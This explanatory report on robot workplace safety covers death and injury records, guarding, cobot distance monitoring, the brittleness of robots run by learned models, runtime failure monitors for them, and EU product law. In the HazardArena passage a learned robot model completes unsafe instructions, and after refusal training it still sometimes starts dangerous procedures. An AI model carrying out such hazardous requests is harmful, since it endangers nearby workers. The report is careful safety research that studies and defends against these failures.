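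At least 24 of the 41 people died while somebody was doing maintenance on the robot. The descriptions specify the task in 17 of those cases, and in 12 it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. These small tasks account for at least 29% of all deaths. Both figures are minimums because many older descriptions were short. Maintenance appears in 42% of the descriptions up to 2004 and in 73% of the later ones, but the increase may largely reflect better reporting.

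Nobody has measured how many hours people spend on these tasks, so the risk per hour is unknown. It is probably much higher than in normal production. If maintenance made up 5% of the hours that people spend around robots, 24 of 41 deaths would mean a death rate per hour about 27 times that of the remaining hours:

(24/41 ÷ 0.05) / (17/41 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 27

If it made up 20%, the ratio would be about six.

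The totals depend heavily on how researchers search. Safety+Health's *NIOSH center to focus on safe integration of robots in the workplace* reports an earlier NIOSH count of 61 robot-related deaths from 1992 to 2015, 20 more than Layne found over a longer period. Layne excluded cases in which the word "robot" described only the victim's usual job, which may explain part of the difference. He believes his search missed some deaths. Anandan (2015), in *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine*, found only 27 deaths in OSHA incident reports from 1984 to 2013. Keyword searches can also return irrelevant cases. For example, the deaths listed under "robot" in OSHA's *Accident Search Results* include an employee who died of natural causes in April 2023.

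Robot deaths are rare, as Anandan concludes by comparing the 27 deaths with the 4,585 people who died at work in the United States in 2013 alone. But most of those people never worked near a robot, so the comparison is of little use for judging the danger to a technician who enters a cell every day.

Studies of injuries have more cases. Employers must report severe injuries such as amputations to OSHA, and Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in those reports for 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, mainly amputating fingers and fracturing heads and torsos. The researchers asked for more structured and detailed reports. *Identifying human-robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes* (2025) sorted 303 accident reports into seven types, and "unexpected activation" made up more than 60%. The 2024 death also involved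 unexpected activation, but the category does not separate out victims who were doing maintenance. In an older Swedish series of 36 injuries, cited by Sanderson and colleagues, 14 happened during normal operation and 15 during repair, programming or setup.

The largest US data set comes from Ohio. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, identified 1,076 claims, 85% of which involved no more than a week off work. Hazards other than being near a moving arm included overexertion, such as lifting parts while loading a robot (21% of claims), and falls, slips and trips (11%). The robot had no power in at least 202 cases.

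Annual claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have contributed. This is plausible, but they lacked reliable employee numbers for every employer, so they could not calculate injury rates. Their data also exclude most very large employers, which insure themselves, while at least 29 of the 41 deaths in Layne's study occurred at employers with more than 100 staff.

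### Broken rules and missing procedures

Investigators have often blamed the victim. Sanderson and colleagues at NIOSH examined the July 1984 death of a 34-year-old die-cast operator. He had just completed a week's training that warned against entering the cell while the robot was running, and coworkers who had seen him do so had told him not to. He went in again, apparently to clear scrap metal from the floor with an air hose. The rear of the robot pinned him against a steel post, and he died five days later. The investigators wrote that his own behaviour may have been the major factor. They also compared the case with four deaths in Japan and found that all five victims had experience with robots, had entered to correct a problem, and had violated a safety measure, deliberately or by accident.

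This explanation accounts for the operator's presence in the cell, but the same investigation contains evidence that the layout and the robot's program were much of the reason he died. The interlocked gate stood in a line of safety rails, with an open gap of 32 inches (81 centimetres) at one end and 19 inches at the other. The operator was pinned against a safety post that the company had added to stop the arm if it moved erratically. Neither he nor the management had recognised that a person could get caught between the post and the back of the robot. After the robot stalled against his chest, it kept pushing to complete its programmed movement, and his coworkers could not free him with the first hand-held control unit they tried.

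A ban on entering makes every entry a violation, even when the job cannot be done from outside. In a Michigan accident documented by Michigan State University, the robots' hand-held controllers were on the far side of the gate, and employees had to cross the cell to fetch them. The state regulator cited the employer for failing to protect staff from the robot's motion. Some victims did nothing wrong. Williams was following an instruction, and in June 2023 a woman in Jangseong, South Korea, was cleaning robot equipment when a colleague accidentally started the machine and the arm killed her, The Asia Business Daily reported.

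Legal findings do not settle whether a machine's designers provided a safe way to do the job either. The Asia Business Daily's *Maeil Dairies Cleared of Serious Accident Charges* reports that in January 2025 Korean prosecutors dropped a case against a dairy company's chief executive over a worker's death at a conveyor belt, which was attributed to the worker's negligence. This is probably the 2022 death that Kim mentions, in which a robot crushed a worker at a milk factory in Pyeongtaek. The prosecutors had to decide whether they could charge an executive, which is a separate question from whether the machine was designed so that the job could be done safely.

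A safe method does exist for many of these jobs. Layne recommends shutting off the power completely and locking it out, which means that the worker fastens a padlock to the power switch and keeps the key until the job is done. It would have prevented several of the accidents above, but it has a limit:

| Situation | Gate interlock | Padlock on the power switch | Sensors covering the whole cell |
|---|---|---|---|
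| Worker climbs over the fence | No effect | Robot cannot start | Robot stops |
| Worker shuts the gate from inside | Allows a restart | Robot cannot start | Robot stays stopped |
| Colleague presses reset outside | Allows a restart | Robot cannot start | Robot stays stopped |
| Worker must see the robot move to find the fault | Blocks the job | Blocks the job | Blocks the job |

Workers have the strongest reason to defeat a safeguard in the situation described in the last row. In December 2022, a technician in Nebraska was adjusting a spring on a robot welding carousel and asked the operator to rotate the table so that he could watch it. Part of the welder hit his thigh, according to the injury report reproduced by RecallCheck. A padlock would have prevented the injury, but it would also have kept the table from rotating while he watched.

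Designers can allow for a person inside the guarded area by letting the robot run slowly while that person holds a control that stops it on release. In 1986, Sanderson and colleagues recommended slow speeds for programming inside the cell, and the usual limit is now 250 millimetres per second. If the person takes half a second to react, the arm moves 12.5 centimetres in that time, compared with a metre at two metres per second. The person at risk also controls the motion, unlike the technician in Nebraska.

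The industry has known about recovery work for decades, and an older OSHA manual describes how programming and maintenance bring people inside the robot's reach. But individual plants often lacked a usable procedure for the particular fault that occurred. Rule-breaking does contribute to accidents, and training and supervision can reduce it. However, climbing in to clear a jam is reasonably foreseeable misuse, which product safety law expects manufacturers to consider. A design that is safe only if nobody does this fails to account for an ordinary part of factory work.

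### Robots without a fence

Collaborative robots, or cobots, share a workspace with people, so their designers cannot assume that it is empty. One common safeguard, speed and separation monitoring, measures the distance between person and robot and slows or stops the robot before they can touch. In simplified form, the distance it must maintain is

S = v(t₁ + t₂) + wt₁ + b + m

Here v is the person's speed towards the robot and w is the robot's speed towards the person. The system needs time t₁ to react and the robot then needs time t₂ to stop, covering a braking distance b. The margin m allows for measurement errors and for a hand reaching ahead of the body. Suppose v is 1.6 metres per second, w is 1 metre per second, t₁ is 0.1 seconds, t₂ is 0.3 seconds, b is 0.15 metres and m is 0.2 metres. The table shows how the required distance changes if one of these assumptions is wrong.

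| Situation | Distance required |
|---|---|
| As assumed | 1.09 m |
| The person runs at 3 m/s | 1.65 m |
| The system takes 0.2 s longer to react | 1.61 m |
| A heavier load doubles the stopping time and braking distance | 1.72 m |

A system set to 1.09 metres would not stop the robot before a running person reached it. The designers have to make assumptions about how fast people move, how quickly the sensors respond and what the robot is carrying, although they no longer need to assume that nobody is there.

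The German research organisation Fraunhofer has built a version called PARU that projects a visible line of light around the robot. The system compares images from two cameras with the expected image. If a hand or even a finger interrupts the line, the robot slows down or stops. The line moves with the robot, and the system switches off if a camera or projector fails. Fraunhofer developed it partly for robots controlled by learned models, because nobody can yet show that AI-generated movements are safe under the existing standards. PARU does not need to predict the model's next movement, provided that it has the robot's current state and the robot can stop in time.

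Another safeguard permits contact but limits its force. Fraunhofer tested the pain thresholds of more than 100 people, and planners can use such thresholds to calculate the robot's maximum speed. The calculation is valid only for a particular arm, tool and load. If someone later replaces a padded gripper with a sharp tool, contact at the same speed may cause a serious wound even though the robot works as before.

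The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robot safety, refers to collaborative applications because whether a robot is safe to work beside depends on the task. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers complete systems and their integration. The revision incorporates most of the guidance on fenceless work that ISO published separately in 2016 as ISO/TS 15066. The company that installs the robot must assess the arm together with its tool, workpiece, surroundings and foreseeable human behaviour. Fences remain an accepted safeguard and are often still the practical choice for a fast, heavy arm. The revision also has more explicit requirements for the reliability of safety functions, which matter more when a sensor and a program replace a physical barrier.

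There is little evidence yet on whether fenceless robots injure people more or less often than fenced ones. Suresh and colleagues classed 76% of the Ohio claims as collaborative, but they applied that label to tasks such as welding, assembly and material handling, and their data begin in 2001, before cobots were common in factories. The 76% figure is therefore not good evidence that cobots are dangerous. In 55% of the claims, they could not determine whether the robot was in a cage. Of the rest, 150 involved a caged robot and 336 an uncaged one, but these figures cannot show which is safer without the number of hours people worked near each kind. Suresh and colleagues suggest that future injury reports include the robot's model number, which would at least let researchers identify the machines designed for work without a fence.

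## Robots run by learned models: new objects, instructions and people

Most of the robots in those accidents repeated a programmed movement. A newer kind of robot takes a typed or spoken request, such as "put the carrot on the plate", and a neural network called a vision-language-action model (VLA) computes the movement from the request and the camera images. All the robots in the following studies run on learned models. The evidence comes from laboratories and simulators, so it contains no injury rates.

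### From a picture and a sentence to a movement

*SAFE* (2025), a paper on detecting failures in these models, describes the control loop:

1. The model receives the current camera images, the instruction and the state of the robot, such as the position of its arm.
2. It converts them into long lists of numbers, called hidden states.
3. From the hidden states it calculates a chunk of H actions, [a_t, a_{t+1}, …, a_{t+H−1}]. Each action is a small movement of the arm or gripper.
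4. The robot carries out the first H′ of these actions.
5. The model receives new images and calculates the next chunk.

Developers usually start with a model trained on large numbers of images and texts, then train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks correctly, often with a person steering the arm. The models differ mainly in how they produce actions. OpenVLA, an open-source model, calculates one action at a time. π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, starts with random numbers and refines them in several steps into a chunk of consecutive actions.

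The manual of a conventional palletising robot can list the box sizes and weights it handles, but nobody writes such a list for a vision-language-action model (VLA). The recordings used to train a VLA contain particular objects, camera positions, starting poses and phrases. The model can handle some situations beyond these, but its developers cannot tell from the data where that ability ends. *SAFE* reports typical success rates of 80 to 90% on tasks from the training data and 30 to 60% on new ones.

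Testing does not produce a limit on use that a manual could state either. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) made one-word changes to requests to π0 and measured its success in simulation. Adding "purple" to a request about an aubergine raised success by 61 percentage points in one task and lowered it by 30 in another. Writing "pepsi" instead of "Pepsi" raised success by 44 points.

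### Changing the scene

LIBERO, a collection of 130 simulated tabletop tasks, is the most widely used test for VLAs, and many models succeed in more than 90% of attempts. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks except for tiny shifts in the objects' starting positions. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how far the envelope extends.

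*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) tested ten models while changing one factor at a time: the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise or the layout of the objects. Most of the better models did comparatively little worse when the lighting or background changed, but far worse when the camera's viewpoint or the arm's starting pose changed.

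Later researchers have used the same test on newer models. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports results for ABot-M0, which had no extra training for the changed scenes. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports results for a model that also learns to predict how the scene will change. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

| Model | Original scene | Camera moved | Different starting pose | Reworded request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
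| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 |
| ABot-M0 | 96.8 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 83.9 |
| ΔWAM | 98.2 | 60.9 | 96.2 | 91.2 |

ΔWAM has nearly closed the gap for starting poses. Camera changes are still a problem, since even the best competitor in that comparison reached only about 76%. Progress on one kind of change does not guarantee progress on another. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a model with a separate planner that is unaffected by reworded instructions, yet its success falls from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moves. Ordinary engineering, such as adding a second camera on the robot's wrist, can solve part of the problem. OpenVLA-OFT has a wrist camera, and a version without it succeeded in only 16.8% of attempts after the main camera had moved.

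Zhou and colleagues looked at what the arm does when it fails. When they asked a model to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket but replaced the bottle with a tin of soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle without replacing it, the gripper closed on air where the bottle usually stood. For OpenVLA and π0, success fell to zero once they moved an object more than 0.2 units from its usual position. The newer π0.5 still worked at about twice that distance. The models had apparently memorised where to reach, which is enough to score well on a test in which objects hardly move.

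Physical robots show similar weaknesses. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) installed a public version of π0 that its developers had already trained for the same type of robot. It failed every preliminary trial, and they had to train it on 20 demonstrations from their own laboratory. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a two-armed robot wiped up a spill in 82% of attempts with the white and grey towels used in training, but in 52% of 50 attempts with a green one. That robot used a smaller model trained for a single task, not a VLA.

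### How people ask

Fei and colleagues also gave the models a blank instruction. OpenVLA-OFT's success on one group of tasks hardly changed, because the scene alone identified the task it had practised there. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success dropped almost to zero, and the arm often fetched the original object. They conclude that the models tend to ignore instructions completely.

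That conclusion is too strong. In the same study, π0 lost 33 points when only the wording changed, so the words must have some effect. Watts and Cui offer the better explanation that a model responds to language only where its training has taught it to. Convoluted wording cut π0.5's success from 97% to 47% on tasks from its final stage of training, but made almost no difference on other tasks, where it succeeded about half the time whatever the wording. On a familiar task, it switched on a stove every time when told to "switch on the stove" but 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (2026) adds that when a synonym replaces a word in the instruction, a model may still move towards the right object and then fail to finish the task.

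These studies use complete instructions, but people leave a lot out. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, showed 50 people videos of 15 tasks and asked them to write what they would say to another person. The length of the 750 instructions rose only from 9 words for tasks with a single movement to 16 words for tasks with three or more. For the longer tasks, people stated about a fifth of the separate movements and left the listener to infer the rest.

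Xu and Wu then had a language model write instructions in these styles for 120 simulated tasks, and ran π0.5 ten times on each version. The robot succeeded in 38.0% of attempts when the instruction named every action, object and destination, 26.9% when it left out the object and destination, and 22.8% when it gave only the purpose, as in "I want the objects sorted by color". On longer tasks, even with full information, the robot did better when it received the commands one at a time. Returning the arm to its home pose between commands added another 11.8 points.

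Watts and Cui propose a partial remedy that leaves the robot's model unchanged. A language model rewrites each request once, following ten to twenty rules learned from earlier trials, such as always keeping the word "plate" instead of changing it to "dish". This raised π0's success rate by a relative 16 to 27% on tasks that were not used to produce the rules. However, if a worker does not mention the destination, the rewriting model has to guess it.

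A clear instruction in a familiar form can also be dangerous. *HazardArena* (2026) tested the π0 model on a physical arm with five families of tasks, each containing two safe instructions and one unsafe instruction that called for similar movements. The robot had been trained only on safe examples and had not learned when to refuse to hand something over. It completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the unsafe ones.

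### An unfamiliar tool at the workbench

These weaknesses can combine, as in this invented example. A robot arm puts tools away at an assembly bench. Its engineers trained a VLA on several hundred demonstrations. In all of them, a straight screwdriver lies on a mat, the arm starts from its home pose, and the request is "put the screwdriver in the tray". The arm has no fence around it, but conventional safety functions limit its speed to 250 millimetres per second and stop it if it meets a force above a set limit.

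| What the worker does | Premise that fails | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Holds out a two-kilogram torque wrench | The object resembles those in the demonstrations and lies on the mat | Reaches towards the mat, and closes on the end of the handle when the worker moves the wrench into its path |
| Says "Put that away, please" | The request names an object and a destination | Lifts the wrench and stops above the bench |
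| Tries the usual sentence about the screwdriver | Each request begins with an empty gripper in the home pose | Moves unevenly, and the heavy end of the wrench starts to turn |
| Reaches in to steady the wrench | Nobody touches the load or blocks the camera during a movement | Meets the worker's hand and stops, as designed |

The wrench keeps turning, slips out of the stationary gripper and lands on the worker's foot. No part of the robot was faulty, and the safety functions did what their specification required. The safety engineers also made the last assumption, that a stopped robot was no longer dangerous.

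A conventional robot would also have reached for the mat, but it would have done so every time, and the worker would soon have learned not to offer it anything else. When a robot can follow instructions in ordinary language, people are more likely to try new things with it, and because it sometimes succeeds, they have no clear point at which to stop.

The worker also had no good way to find the cause. After the second step, the arm might have stopped because of the wrench, the wording or the worker's sleeve in the camera image. Rephrasing the request was sensible, but by then the arm was in an unfamiliar pose. A useful rule for such a bench would be to have someone take the tool out of the gripper and then return the arm to its home position before trying again. Xu and Wu's results suggest that this would help.

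### Reading signs of failure

A runtime monitor could stop the arm before the worker reaches in. *SAFE* trains a very small network to compute a failure score from the hidden states of the vision-language-action (VLA) model, just before the model turns them into actions. The researchers ran the robot many times and labelled each run as a success or a failure, but did not have to mark when a run went wrong. In one version, the score adds up the signs of failure over the whole run.

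An alarm sounds when the score crosses a threshold that varies with elapsed time. The researchers set this threshold with a conformal method, based on the scores of earlier successful runs. If they choose a false-alarm rate of 5%, at most 5% of new successful runs should cross the threshold, provided they resemble the earlier ones.

FAIL-Detect, a detector developed by Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, needs no examples of failure, which is useful because nobody can collect an example of every failure in advance. It learns what the camera images and arm positions look like during successful runs and gives unfamiliar ones a high score. It can therefore give a high score when nothing is going wrong, since a robot may handle an unfamiliar object, such as a green towel, without trouble.

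The reported accuracy is moderate:

| Detector | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Simulation, new tasks | Ranks a failed run above a successful one in 78% of pairs |
| SAFE | Physical arm, tasks used in training | 87% of pairs |
| SAFE | Physical arm, new tasks | 64% of pairs |
| FAIL-Detect | Simulation | Balanced accuracy of about 76% |
| FAIL-Detect | Physical robot | Balanced accuracy of about 74% |

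Guessing would give 50% on either measure. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that set off the alarm and the share of successes that do not. The FAIL-Detect figures are also somewhat inflated, because they average the results of whichever scoring method did best in each setting, while a factory would have to choose one method beforehand.

Suppose that a detector catches 74% of failures and leaves 74% of successful runs alone, and that a robot fails in 50 of 1,000 runs. The detector then catches 37 failures and misses 13, but it interrupts 0.26 × 950 = 247 successful runs. Only about one alarm in eight is genuine, and workers would soon stop taking the alarms seriously. *RESCUE* (2026) compared outcomes with and without an intervention in 1,562 runs. Some detectors that scored well on accuracy and timing still did more harm than good once false alarms and the downsides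 of intervening were counted.

A failure detector's promised false-alarm rate is least reliable in unforeseen use cases. In three of the five settings in *SAFE*, successful runs on new tasks set off the alarm more often than the chosen rate allowed. In new conditions, FAIL-Detect sometimes flagged most runs on the physical robot as failures. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues reduced the problem by recalibrating with successful runs from the new conditions, but no such runs are available for a situation nobody expected. They also note that many of the successful runs in new conditions were slow or jerky, so some of these alarms may have been reasonable.

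Rajaprakash and colleagues added clutter, new objects and reworded requests to the runs they used to train and calibrate the failure detector SAFE. On the physical arm with the π0 model, this raised the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, from 0.41 to 0.54. An alarm that sounded on every run would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed. With another model, π0-FAST, the improved detector scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for the constant alarm. The added variations are useful, but they prepare the detector only for changes that someone anticipated.

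### The time an alarm leaves

An alarm is most useful before the arm moves. For π0-FAST in simulation, SAFE raised the alarm after the first step in 40% of failures, which suggests that the model's hidden states already contained signs of a difficult task. A robot could then refuse the task or ask for help, and would need no distance to stop.

Other warnings come late. In examples from the physical arm in *SAFE*, the alarm sounded after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. FAIL-Detect's score also jumped when the gripper lost its hold. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues compared detection times with the length of a successful run. That is a lenient standard, because a robot can injure someone's hand long before the task would have ended.

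*SAFE* gives no stopping time for the arm, so the following figures are illustrative. Suppose the model takes a new picture every 0.5 seconds, the detector needs 0.04 seconds to calculate its score, and the arm takes 0.3 seconds to brake evenly to a stop. If something goes wrong just after a picture, the arm needs up to 0.84 seconds to stop. In that time it travels

0.25 × (0.54 + 0.3/2) ≈ 0.17 metres

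at 250 millimetres per second, or 0.69 metres at one metre per second. A load that slips out at a height of one metre reaches the floor in 0.45 seconds, before the detector has finished calculating.

Taking pictures more often would shorten the delay, but the models are already slow to run. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) warns that a slow detector can itself disturb the control loop and push the robot into unfamiliar states. Its detector uses numbers that the VLA has already calculated and needs no examples of failure. In simulation and on six physical tasks, it often did better than much slower methods.

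### Whether a conventional safety layer is enough

Some engineers would accept that the model makes mistakes and surround it with conventional safety functions that limit the robot's speed and force and keep it a minimum distance from people. As with run-time assurance in aircraft, nobody then has to prove anything about the neural network. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* cites ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, a technical report that covers the use of non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. The argument for this approach is convincing when the hazard is a blow from the arm itself, because an independent circuit can limit the arm's speed and force whatever the model commands.

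The objection is that many harms occur within those limits. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) applied safety rules to simulated runs of existing models. Fifteen tabletop models succeeded in more than 90% of attempts, yet 18 to 28% of their runs broke at least one rule. Some rules covered excessive contact, which a force limit could reduce, while others covered knocking into nearby objects or holding an object unstably. *SafeStage* (2026) describes cases in which a robot completes its task but leaves a hazard behind, for example by removing an object that was supporting another. Counting collisions does not reveal such cases, because a robot has to touch things to do its job.

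| Harm | Why the safety layer does not prevent it | What might |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped load | The arm is within its limits while the load falls | Checking weight and grip before lifting high |
| Wrong part fitted | The movement and force are the same as for the right part | Identifying the part independently, for example by barcode |
| Sharp tool carried towards a person | The limits were calculated for a blunt gripper | Keeping sharp tools out of reach |
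| Stack left without support | The robot never touches the object that falls | Inspecting the scene afterwards |
| Dangerous request carried out | Every movement is permitted | Training the model to refuse, or human approval |

The 2-kilogram wrench has a kinetic energy of ½ × 2 × 0.25² ≈ 0.06 joules when the arm carries it at 250 millimetres per second. If the arm drops it, it has 2 × 9.81 × 1 ≈ 20 joules after falling one metre, over 300 times as much. Most of this energy comes from gravity, so limiting the arm's speed does little to reduce it, and stopping the arm sooner makes no difference once the wrench is loose.

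A robot that fits the wrong part can injure someone who has never been near it, such as the driver of a car with the wrong bolt in its brakes. Conventional robots also make this mistake, but often in long runs with a single cause, so an inspector can find the problem by checking a sample. A learned model's errors may depend on the lighting or on how somebody phrased the request. Those errors could be scattered through production, and an inspector might have to check every part.

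Much of the disagreement depends on who decides what the robot holds. As with cobots, the calculated limits on speed and force are valid only for a particular tool and load. A conventional robot keeps the same tool until somebody changes it, whereas one run by a VLA can pick up whatever is within reach, such as the knife that the physical arm in *SAFE* had to put on a plate. The limits can then become wrong without anyone altering the robot. Engineers can keep them valid by allowing only light, blunt objects into the work area. The safety layer then makes most of the model's errors tolerable, and the usual result is a spoiled part. However, the factory loses some of the flexibility for which it chose a learned model. With heavy or sharp objects, or parts on which someone's life will depend, the safety layer is necessary but not enough.

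Teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests reduces some of the remaining risk. In *HazardArena*, adding refusals to the training sharply reduced the number of unsafe tasks that the physical robot completed, and the robot remained about as good at safe tasks. In some trials, though, the robot began a dangerous procedure and failed only because it lost its grip. A more dexterous model with the same training could have finished the procedure, so a low number of completed unsafe tasks doesn't prove good judgement.

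## Listing misuse before release: hazard analysis and product safety law

The engineers in the tool-bench example had planned for a blow from the arm but not for a dropped wrench. Product safety law requires manufacturers to look for such harms before they sell a machine, and hazard analysis provides methods for finding them. Both developed around conventional automation, and regulators and engineers are now extending them to learned components.

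### What a manufacturer must foresee

ISO 12100, the international standard for assessing machinery risks, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the designer did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. Its examples include reacting by reflex when a machine malfunctions, doing a task the easiest way, and working under pressure to keep the machine running. Climbing a fence to free a jammed part fits at least two of these, whether or not it breaks a rule.

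The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, has almost the same definition but defines misuse by reference to the instructions for use. Manufacturers must include such misuse when they set the limits of the machine, identify its hazards and estimate the risks. They must first make the design safe, then add guards and other protective measures, and finally warn users about the risks that remain, so a line in the manual that forbids entry is not enough where a better design or a guard was possible.

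Some of the requirements address hazards much like those in the robot accidents. The operator must be able to check from each control position that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, a warning signal must come early enough for people to leave the zone or prevent the start. Where parts are likely to jam, the manufacturer must, when appropriate, supply equipment to free them safely.

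Most of these requirements apply only under conditions that the manufacturer foresaw or in "foreseeable abnormal situations", so an unforeseeable case falls outside them. The regulation deals with such cases mainly after they arise. If a machine meets every requirement and still endangers people, the national authorities must make the company remove the danger, withdraw the product or recall it.

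The regulation also covers "self-evolving behaviour". The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that may arise as the machine's behaviour evolves, if the evolution is intended and the hazards are foreseeable at the time of sale. The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Even while learning, it must not change its own settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard. Its safety software must also record data on safety-related decisions, and this data must be kept for a year.

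The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires an outside body to assess safety components whose self-evolving behaviour relies on machine learning. For other devices that detect people, manufacturers who follow the relevant standards can do the assessment themselves. Neither of the regulation's two lists of definitions explains "self-evolving". A network that adapts in service clearly qualifies. A network that engineers train once and then freeze is harder to classify, because its behaviour comes from machine learning but no longer evolves.

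The EU's AI Act goes further in two respects. Its definition of foreseeable misuse, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, includes the results of interaction with other systems as well as of human behaviour. For example, two warehouse robots might each stop to wait for the other. According to the text of Article 9 reprinted by DATUREX, a German consultancy, the Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to evaluate further risks that monitoring data reveal after sale. Providers therefore have to add to their original list of risks.

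### When the rules apply

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed machinery from the part of the AI Act whose high-risk duties apply directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. Without this change, a machine with a vision system that detects people, for example, could have fallen under two sets of rules and needed two assessments, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a note from the French workplace safety organisation EUROGIP.

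| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the AI Act's general rules |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, replacing a directive from 2006 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for AI in listed uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in other regulated products, such as medical devices |
| By 2 August 2028 | The new AI requirements for machinery |

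In Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, the European Trade Union Confederation objects to the change. It describes a forklift whose AI-based emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record of why, and warns that machinery will have no equivalent AI-specific obligations until the Commission acts. This is partly right, since the Machinery Regulation has no counterpart yet to the AI Act's rules on training data, but it does have the rules on self-evolving behaviour, including the one on recording safety decisions. Those records serve only to prove conformity when a national authority asks, so the rule gives workers and safety representatives no right to see them. The high-risk duties for products had not started to apply when lawmakers moved machinery, so the change delayed a future protection and made its content less certain.

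Technical standards are late as well. A manufacturer who follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially recognised, is presumed to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had by then published only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management.

It is also unclear how far the rules will reach beyond obvious safety devices. Under the omnibus, an AI component counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce danger, or if its failure would endanger people or property. A vision system that checks for people meets the first condition. A vision-language-action model that moves a robot arm serves production, but its failure could injure someone. The omnibus's introductory text excludes systems that serve only purposes such as automation or convenience.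 Draft Commission guidelines, as summarised in the law firm Paul, Weiss's *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, are stricter and do not exempt a component with such a label if a realistic failure would create a physical hazard. The guidelines' approach is better suited to robots controlled by learned models, because the model that performs the task also creates most of the danger.

### Known and unknown scenarios

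ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, deals with harm from a system that has no fault but is not good enough for the situation, such as a camera system that fails to recognise a pedestrian in unusual clothing. It also covers foreseeable misuse by drivers. The standard divides scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Clear road in daylight | Low sun blinds the camera |
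| Unknown | Nobody listed it, but the car copes | Nobody listed it, and the car may hurt someone |

Engineers reduce the known hazardous area by improving the design or restricting where the car may drive. They reduce the unknown hazardous area by looking for new scenarios in analysis, tests and real traffic. Each scenario they find moves to the upper row. The backlog of confirmation requests in San Francisco was in the lower row until the power cut.

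Engineers can only estimate how much remains unknown. If test cars cover a million kilometres of representative traffic without meeting a new hazardous scenario, engineers can be 95% confident that such scenarios occur fewer than about three times per million kilometres. That result helps little with a city-wide power cut, which may not happen during the test.

Makers of factory robots can use the four areas to organise their work, but the standard's methods and examples are designed for vehicles in traffic. The scheme also includes no method for finding the scenarios in the lower row.

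### STPA and a robot cell

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and her colleagues developed, is a method for finding possible misuses. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control loops, look for commands that would be unsafe, and work out why a person or a program might give those commands.

In a hypothetical robot cell, a fast, conventionally programmed arm stacks boxes behind a fence. Two ceiling cameras feed a neural network, trained and frozen by the manufacturer, that reports whether the cell is empty. A conventional safety controller gives the arm power if the network reports "empty", the gate is closed and somebody outside presses reset.

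The loss to prevent is an injury to a person. Leveson, whom Dobbe quotes, defines a hazard as a state of the system that leads to an accident when combined with the worst surrounding conditions. Here the hazard is that the arm has full power while someone is within its reach. A wrong report from the network is one possible cause. Defining the hazard this way keeps analysts from looking only at the network, since the arm could also have power for other reasons.

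The control loop includes two people:

| Who or what controls | Commands | Information received | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety controller | Gives or cuts power | Gate switch, reset button, network's report | "Empty" means that nobody is inside |
| Colleague at the panel | Presses reset | "Cell clear" on a screen, a partial view through the fence | The screen is right |
| Maintenance worker | Opens the gate, clears the fault | Sight and sound of the arm | The arm cannot start with someone inside |

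The analysts then take each command and ask about four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the safety controller, the answers include these:

| Kind of unsafe command | Example |
|---|---|
| A necessary command is missing | The controller does not cut power when someone climbs in |
| A command is given when it is unsafe | It gives power while a worker is inside |
| A command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | It cuts power only after the arm has reached the worker |
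| A command ends too soon or lasts too long | It keeps the power off for ten seconds after last detecting the worker, who is still inside |

In the first scenario, a maintenance worker kneels behind the conveyor to free a crushed box. The worker is out of both cameras' view, so the network outputs "empty". The colleague sees "Cell clear" on the screen and presses reset. Every part has met its specification, including the network, whose output was correct for the images it received.

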